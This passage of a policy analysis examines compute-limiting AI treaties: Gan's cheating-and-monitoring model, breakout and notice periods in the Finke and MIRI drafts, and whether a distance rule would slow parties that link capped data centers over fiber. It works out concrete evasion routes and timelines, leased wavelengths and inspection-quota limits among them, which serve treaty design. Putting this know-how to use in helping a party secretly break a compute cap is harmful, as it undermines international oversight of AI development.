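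Gan then asks when a country would be tempted to cheat. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret breakout 3.2. Monitoring finds cheating at random, at an average rate of m findings per month. Over a response window of w months, the chance of catching a cheat is 1 − e^(−mw), and a cheat who is caught ends up in the race. The critical window follows in three steps:

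- Cheating stops paying when m × w reaches ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or about 0.383.
- Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, and monitoring costs it 27 times m, so it will accept at most 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.0556 findings per month.
- The shortest window that works is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls below this threshold after 18.9 months of pause, and the countries would then no longer be willing to pay for enough monitoring.

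The critical window is long enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but at that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. By the same formula, limiting its chance of success to 10 percent would take a window of about 41 months, even with the most monitoring the countries would pay for.

The numbers also depend heavily on values that Gan chose for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from 18.9 months to 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement. Gan treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although the leader still reaches the final level of capability first in the simulation. Gan represents the leader's own temptation to cheat with an assumed window of 12 months. The results are worse for more equal rivals. A follower with as many chips as the leader, but six months behind at the start, would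 catch up in 4.4 months.

### Adding linking to Gan's model

Gan treats each country's chips as a single stock, regardless of where they are. If a cheating country first had to link its sites, it would take longer to catch up, by however long the linking took. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests that one extra month would keep the agreement viable until about month 23 instead of month 18.9, provided that monitors were as likely to notice the linking as the training.

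However, in this model the other country responds by restarting its own development, and any delay in restarting uses up some of the response window. A one-month delay makes the agreement end earlier, at month 14.8. If both countries have capped sites and both need a month to link them, the two effects cancel. Slow linking helps the other country only if it can respond in another way, such as with sanctions, or if its own sites are easier to link.

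*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar problem with rules built into chips. A country that has secretly prepared a way around the rules can use it at once, while its rival may need time to disable the restrictions on its own chips. If the agreement relies only on verification, the rival can abandon it as soon as it detects cheating.

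### Two to three years, or four months

A proposal posted on an internet forum in September 2026 applies the Iran deal's method to AI. It would set the limits of a pause so that a skilled, well-funded team needed at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, which includes AI that can improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack. The proposal assumes that AI progress speeds up as models improve and that forecasts of it are poor, so it aims for three years in the hope of getting at least one. Negotiators could allow more chips if the permitted models were weaker, or stronger models if there were fewer chips. Because its author thought self-improving AI might be only one or two years away, meeting the target would require deleting some existing models.

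Such a target would be very sensitive to linking. If negotiators calculated the breakout time from the chips at one site, the actual time would drop as soon as the owner linked several sites.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a much shorter period, four months, but for the notice a country should have to give before leaving an agreement. In Finke's scenario, a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data center. Members must be free to leave in time to stay ahead of that state. Using data from Epoch AI, Finke gives about 4 months for the fastest data center build so far and 12 months for the fastest planned build of a gigawatt site. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less.

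The recommendation assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent the outsider's growth, that data centers won't become faster to build, and that the outsider has to build one. A state that already had several smaller sites could instead lease links between them and finish its training run in about 130 days. Even a member that somehow knew of the decision and gave notice that day would be free to respond only about a week before the run ended.

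### A year's notice in MIRI's draft

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, as the Outer Space Treaty does, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days. The draft's long notice period protects the countries that stay. During that year, the departing state must help certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable.

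Finke wants a notice period short enough for members to react to an outsider, while Scher and colleagues want one long enough to disarm a country that leaves. Neither period gives any warning if a party starts linking its sites without announcing its withdrawal.

The MIRI draft sets much faster deadlines for suspected cheating. An accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. If the Executive Council calls for an inspection, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Those steps would take less than a week of a four-month breakout.

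The delay could come from the Council, which must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block an inspection of its own sites. The draft also allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country, unless the Council changes the limit. If a party had linked 20 sites, visiting each one once would use up the year's allowance.

None of these proposals models the linking of capped sites. Their figures range from four months to three years, partly because they measure different things. A drafter who used one of them as the response window for a site cap would be relying on a number worked out for a different problem.

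### Building a new large site instead

A party could also break a site cap by building one large data center and filling it with new chips or chips from its smaller sites. The table compares this with linking, using Finke's figures for data centers. As before, each total includes a 100-day training run.

| Route | Preparation | Total breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Leasing wavelengths | About 1 month | About 4 months |
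| Lighting existing fiber | About 3 months (rough estimate) | About 6 months |
| New data center, fastest so far | About 4 months | About 7 months |
| New 1,000 km cable, determined state | About 9 months | About 12 months |
| New gigawatt site, fastest planned | 12 months | About 15 months |
| New 1,000 km cable, ordinary firm | 3 to 6 years | 3 to 6 years |

The building times are either records or plans to set them, and presumably depend on having land, power and equipment arranged in advance. Most owners would take longer, and they would also lose training time while they moved chips out of their existing sites.

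Building is slower than linking and much easier to see from satellites, and a site that holds more than the cap allows is a breach however its owner uses it. A party with usable fiber therefore has good reasons to link its sites instead.

Without usable fiber, a party may choose to build a new data center instead of linking existing ones, since an ordinary firm could finish the data center years before a 1,000 km cable. The option to build limits what a treaty can gain by making linking slower. If leasing fiber takes one month and building a data center takes 4 to 12, even a perfect barrier to linking would add only about 3 to 11 months to the breakout time.

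## Would a distance rule add time? Three pairs of sites compared

Linking capped sites over leased wavelengths takes about a month. Treaty drafters might hope to lengthen that time with a distance rule, which would set a minimum distance between capped sites. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time this would add, so the estimates below are inferred from delivery times, construction records and training tests.

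The comparison covers three pairs of sites in the United States. The first two sites are 50 km apart, somewhat closer together than WhiteFiber's data centers in Georgia. The next two are 1,100 km apart, like Microsoft's Fairwater sites, and the last two are 3,000 km apart, roughly the distance from Atlanta to Los Angeles.

| | 50 km | 1,100 km | 3,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way signal delay, straight fiber | 0.25 ms | 5.5 ms | 15 ms |
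| One-way signal delay, typical route | 0.5 ms | 12 ms | 32 ms |
| Amplifier huts | Often none | 11 to 14 | 30 to 39 |
| Cost of digging a new route | $3–5 million | $65–106 million | $177–288 million |
| Linking time, spare lit capacity | Days to a month | Days to a month | Days to a month |
| Linking time, dark fiber | 1 to 3 months | 2 to 4 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Linking time, no fiber, ordinary firm | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 6 years | 5 years or more |
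| Linking time, no fiber, determined state | 2 to 4 months | 6 to 12 months | 12 to 18 months |

Distance adds no time if the party uses spare lit capacity. Dark fiber takes longer to set up over a greater distance because the party has more huts to equip and probably more owners to negotiate with, but crews can work at many huts at once. The dark-fiber estimates are the roughest.

Distance adds the most time where there is no fiber. The state's estimate for a 3,000 km route assumes the same twenty digging teams as for a 1,000 km route, so laying the conduit would take about nine months instead of three.

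### What distance costs in training time

Cables rarely run straight, which adds to the delay. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) quotes a rule of thumb that estimates internet delay by multiplying the straight-line distance by 2.1 and dividing by the speed of light in fiber. In NVIDIA's 1,000 km test, signals took about twice as long as they would over straight fiber, which is close to the rule's estimate.

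With the 2.1 multiplier, if two sites synchronized after every 4.8-second batch and their chips sat idle while the signal traveled, the delay would lengthen a 100-day run by 16 minutes at 50 km, about 6 hours at 1,100 km and about 16 hours at 3,000 km. If the sites synchronized only once every 500 seconds, the total delay at 3,000 km would be nine minutes.

The link would hardly need more capacity either. For a trillion-parameter model, the required capacity rises from 67 terabits per second to 77 at 3,000 km, and two fiber pairs could still carry that.

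In practice the loss can be larger. NVIDIA's, just under 4 percent, would add about four days to a 100-day run.

Travel time alone would double the length of a run with 4.8-second batches only if the signal had to cross 960,000 km of fiber, about two and a half times the distance to the Moon. Limits on bandwidth are far more effective. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limits on the connections between groups of chips, meant to make large training runs about 100 times slower.

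### What distance costs in money

Burying fiber in the United States cost a median of about $18 per foot in 2026, according to TeckNexus' *US fiber build costs rise in 2026*. That is about $59,000 per km, compared with the $96,000 per km that Zayo spent in California. The table uses these two figures as its range and excludes the cost of optics and switches.

Whether this would deter a party depends on the size of its sites. Two sites with 6,000 H100s each would together hold about $375 million worth of chips, at the price in the MIRI draft. Digging a 3,000 km route would cost half to three-quarters as much. For a site the size of Microsoft's in Atlanta, the same route would cost about 1 percent as much as the chips. A distance rule would therefore be a greater financial burden under a low site cap, but only for a party that had to dig.

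The number of huts grows roughly in proportion to distance. Zayo's Oregon–Nevada route has one about every 77 km. JSA's *LSC Supports AI Innovation With New Dark Fiber Route* describes a 500-mile (805 km) route from St. Louis to Tulsa with eight huts, or about one every 100 km.

### A 500-day run on five sites

Suppose a forbidden run would take 500 days at one capped site. Five linked sites could finish it in 100 days if linking didn't slow the run, or in 105 days with the 5 percent allowance in Epoch AI's plan. The total time also depends on how long the party waits for its links.

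| How the party links its five sites | Linking time | Total | Saved by linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links already in use | 0 days | 105 days | 395 days |
| Leased wavelengths | 20 to 30 days | 125 to 135 days | 365 to 375 days |
| Existing dark fiber | About 90 days | About 195 days | About 305 days |
| New 1,000 km cables, determined state | About 270 days | About 375 days | About 125 days |
| New cable, 60-week delivery | At least 420 days | At least 525 days | Nothing |

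The 420 days in the last row cover only delivery of the ribbon cable. Permits and digging on a long route usually take longer. A firm would finish sooner by running the whole job at one site.

Five sites need at least four links, so one slow route can delay the last site. The state's 270 days also depend on having enough crews to build all the cables at once, which would take about 80 teams like Zayo's.

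Whether new cable is worth the wait depends on the size of the run and the number of sites:

**longest useful linking time = time at one site × (1 − 1.05 ÷ number of sites)**

For the 500-day run, this gives a maximum wait of 395 days with five sites and about 238 with two. If a stricter cap made the same run take 1,000 days at one site, a party with five sites could wait up to 790 days. If a cable took 420 days to build, that party would finish the run in 630 days, including the wait, more than a year sooner than at a single site.

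New cable also becomes more attractive if a firm has empty conduit, receives its cable in 20 weeks and installs it in a month. Linking would then take about 170 days, and the firm would finish the 500-day run in about 275 days, including linking. Lower efficiency would matter less. If training across five sites took 25 percent more computing instead of 5 percent, the longest useful wait would fall only from 395 days to 375.

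The party could also start training before the cable was ready, since extra groups of chips can join a run already under way. If one site started on the first day, it would have done 84 percent of the work after 420 days, and the five sites could finish the rest in 17 days. The total would be 437 days, so even the slow cable would save about two months. However, the first site would have to carry out a forbidden run for 14 months without anyone stopping it.

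### How often would a rule force new cable?

A distance rule adds months or years only if it leaves a party with sites that existing fiber doesn't connect. *InterTubes* (Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, 2015) helps show how likely that is in the United States. Its map of the long-distance network, built from carriers' own maps and public records, shows 542 conduits connecting 273 cities, with about four meeting at the average city. The average conduit holds fiber used by four or five carriers.

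The network is densest in the Northeast and along the coasts, and Denver and Salt Lake City are hubs. The largest gaps are in the upper plains and around the Four Corners, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico meet.

Distant cities can still be connected through a series of conduits. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* used this map to calculate the shortest fiber paths between all 7,140 pairs of the country's 120 largest population centers. A rule that moved a site from one of these centers to another would therefore not by itself require a new long-distance route.

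A party also chooses where to put its sites. Seattle, Los Angeles, Denver, Houston, Chicago, New York and Miami are all at least 1,100 km from one another. A party with one site near each city could obey a rule requiring 1,100 km between sites and still have long-distance fiber close to every site. Gaps in the fiber network would matter only if the party had to build in them, for example because it couldn't get enough power elsewhere.

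The map doesn't show whether a particular conduit has spare fiber, and it doesn't cover the last few kilometers to an AI site. Data Center Frontier warns that a site chosen for its power supply can be "power-rich while remaining connectivity-thin". A distance rule might push more sites into such places, but two poorly connected sites would be slow to link even if they were only 50 km apart.

The network has also grown since 2015, and carriers plan to extend it much further. The research firm RVA estimates that providers need to build 92,000 miles of new routes in five years to keep up with data centers, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers will need 92,000 miles of new fiber*. Broadband Breakfast's *Fiber Seen as Critical Infrastructure for AI-Driven Data Center Expansion* (2026) reports that US route mileage may need to nearly double.

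Much of the new cable will follow existing routes. In Zayo's 8,000-mile program, more than 5,000 miles add capacity along ten existing corridors, and about 3,000 miles are on six new routes. According to TeckNexus, one carrier has secured conduit rights on 55 more routes, which will let it add fiber quickly when customers need it.

Some owners may not need a carrier. Mauldin (2026), in *Connecting the AI Revolution*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are building private networks between their important data centers. If those networks have enough spare capacity, a distance rule would add no time for these companies.

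Comparable maps of other countries might lead to a different answer. A distance rule could cause longer delays in a country with few long-distance routes, though such a country is also less likely to have several large AI sites.

### What a rule might achieve

When a rule forces construction, other parties can see much more. US Signal, an American carrier, buys several acres for each amplifier site it builds and installs three-phase power and large generators there, according to the Fiber Broadband Association's *Regional data centers continue middle mile investments* (2026). A new 3,000 km route might need 30 to 39 amplifier sites, while a 50 km route might need none. Each site could involve a land purchase, a permit and a request for power, and the construction might be visible in satellite images.

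Inspectors might also have to check that the huts contain only network equipment. US Signal's huts can serve as small data centers, and customers have asked about putting servers in them for AI processing.

A long route usually crosses more jurisdictions than a short one and may involve several fiber owners. An agreement could require these owners to disconnect a link after a violation. If the route crosses a border, the neighboring government could order its carriers to disconnect the link even if the violator refused. This might take effect within days, much sooner than sanctions.

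The party could reroute its traffic, though, as US cities have an average of four conduits. Sites that synchronize rarely could also keep training through a short interruption. Physically cutting a conduit would be a poor response because it would also interrupt service for other carriers' customers.

If most links would use existing fiber, a distance rule would produce few of these benefits, because the huts would already be there and a small link would need little new equipment in them. Carriers would still know about the link, but an agreement could require them to report it whether the sites were 50 km or 3,000 km apart.

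A large enough minimum distance between sites would also limit how many sites a country could have, which may be the rule's most dependable effect. A rectangle of 4,000 by 2,000 km, about the area of the contiguous United States, has room for only about a dozen sites if they must be at least 1,100 km apart. Combined with a cap on each site, this would limit the total computing power a party could link, however good its fiber. But an agreement could instead limit a country's total number of chips directly, and that limit wouldn't depend on the country's size and shape.

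### Costs and precedents

An 1,100 km rule would leave Germany with only one capped site, because no two points in the country are 900 km apart. A small country would have to put its other sites abroad, while a large one could keep several at home. Smaller countries would have good reason to reject such a rule, especially if they expected their larger rivals to link sites over existing fiber anyway.

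The rule would also affect sites that companies built close together for ordinary reasons. In 2024 SemiAnalysis described three Google sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha, about 15 miles (24 km) from each other, and another about 50 miles (80 km) away. Google was giving them high-bandwidth fiber connections. A 50 km rule would let only one of the three closest sites stay, and an 1,100 km rule would let only one of the four stay.

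The drafter of a distance rule would have to specify whether it measures cable length or straight-line distance. Converge Digest describes a planned fiber route from Columbus to Chicago that is 631 km long, though the cities are about 440 km apart. A rule requiring at least 600 km between sites would allow one in each city if it measured cable length, but not if it measured straight-line distance. An owner could satisfy a cable-length rule by choosing a longer route.

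Financial regulators have considered distance rules for data centers for a different reason, to keep one disaster from disabling both a main site and its backup. SEBI, India's securities regulator, wants exchanges to put their main and recovery data centers in different seismic zones, or at least 500 km apart if that isn't possible. Exchanges must preserve their data if one center fails, so the two need a link, and the required distance doesn't prevent one.

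US regulators decided against a fixed distance. According to WatersTechnology's *US Agencies’ Paper Focuses on Back Office*, a 2002 draft of their guidelines suggested recovery sites hundreds of miles from firms' main offices, but the final version dropped the idea. The Federal Reserve, OCC and SEC's *Interagency Paper on Sound Practices* (2003) says most commenters opposed any minimum distance, mainly because they wanted flexibility on cost and technology.

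Some financial firms also had a technical objection. To recover by the end of the day, they needed synchronous storage, which keeps a copy of the data at each of two sites and treats an update as complete only when it has reached both. Distance delays every transaction, which can limit how far apart the sites are. The same distance slows AI training very little, because thousands of chips can work for several seconds or minutes between exchanges.

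The ABM Treaty's 1,300 km separation is a weak precedent for a similar reason. Interceptor missiles can defend only a limited area, but AI sites have no comparable range limit.

### What the published drafts require instead

None of the published drafts discussed in earlier sections sets a minimum distance between AI sites, though Wasil and colleagues mention location as something an agreement could restrict. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can ask parties to consolidate their chips into fewer facilities. Inspectors might also need to be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any large cluster within 12 hours.

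Scher and colleagues argue that consolidating chips in fewer places limits breakout because the chips are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. Spreading sites out would work against this. Inspectors could visit five sites in one region on a single trip, but might need five trips if the sites were 1,100 km apart. A country with only a few sites could follow both a distance rule and consolidation, but the case for consolidation gives no reason to keep those sites apart.

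The draft also lets large data centers stay where they are if they accept monitoring, while owners of smaller groups of chips may have to move them into larger facilities. It deliberately does not require sites to be away from cities, arguing that a data center could probably be shut down without much harm to its surroundings and that many are already near cities. A distance rule would force some of these large sites to move, at much greater cost to their owners.

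Article VIII of the earlier draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts research on distributed and decentralized training methods, which would make distant sites useful. This could slow further improvements, but NVIDIA and others have already published methods that work over long distances.

### Remote sites without spare fiber

How quickly sites can be linked depends more on their existing connections than on the distance between them. An ordinary firm might need one or two years to link sites 50 km apart with no usable fiber between them, but only a month to link sites 3,000 km apart on a prepared route. A treaty meant to slow linking could therefore try to keep capped sites in remote places without spare fiber. This option is an inference from the linking times and does not appear in any of the drafts.

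Such a rule would be hard to make strict enough. Even a remote site needs a network connection if it serves customers, and low-communication training with compressed updates can need less capacity than serving those customers does. A single fiber pair could carry far more traffic than both would need together.

The agreement would therefore have to limit the equipment at each end of the fiber as well as the number of strands, and require checks on where the traffic went. If these measures worked reliably, the agreement would have little need for remote sites. Inspectors would also find it harder to reach remote sites within 12 hours.

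An isolated site might not stay isolated, because a carrier could build a route past it to serve other customers, as Zayo did between Oregon and Nevada. The site's owner could then connect to that route in months instead of years.
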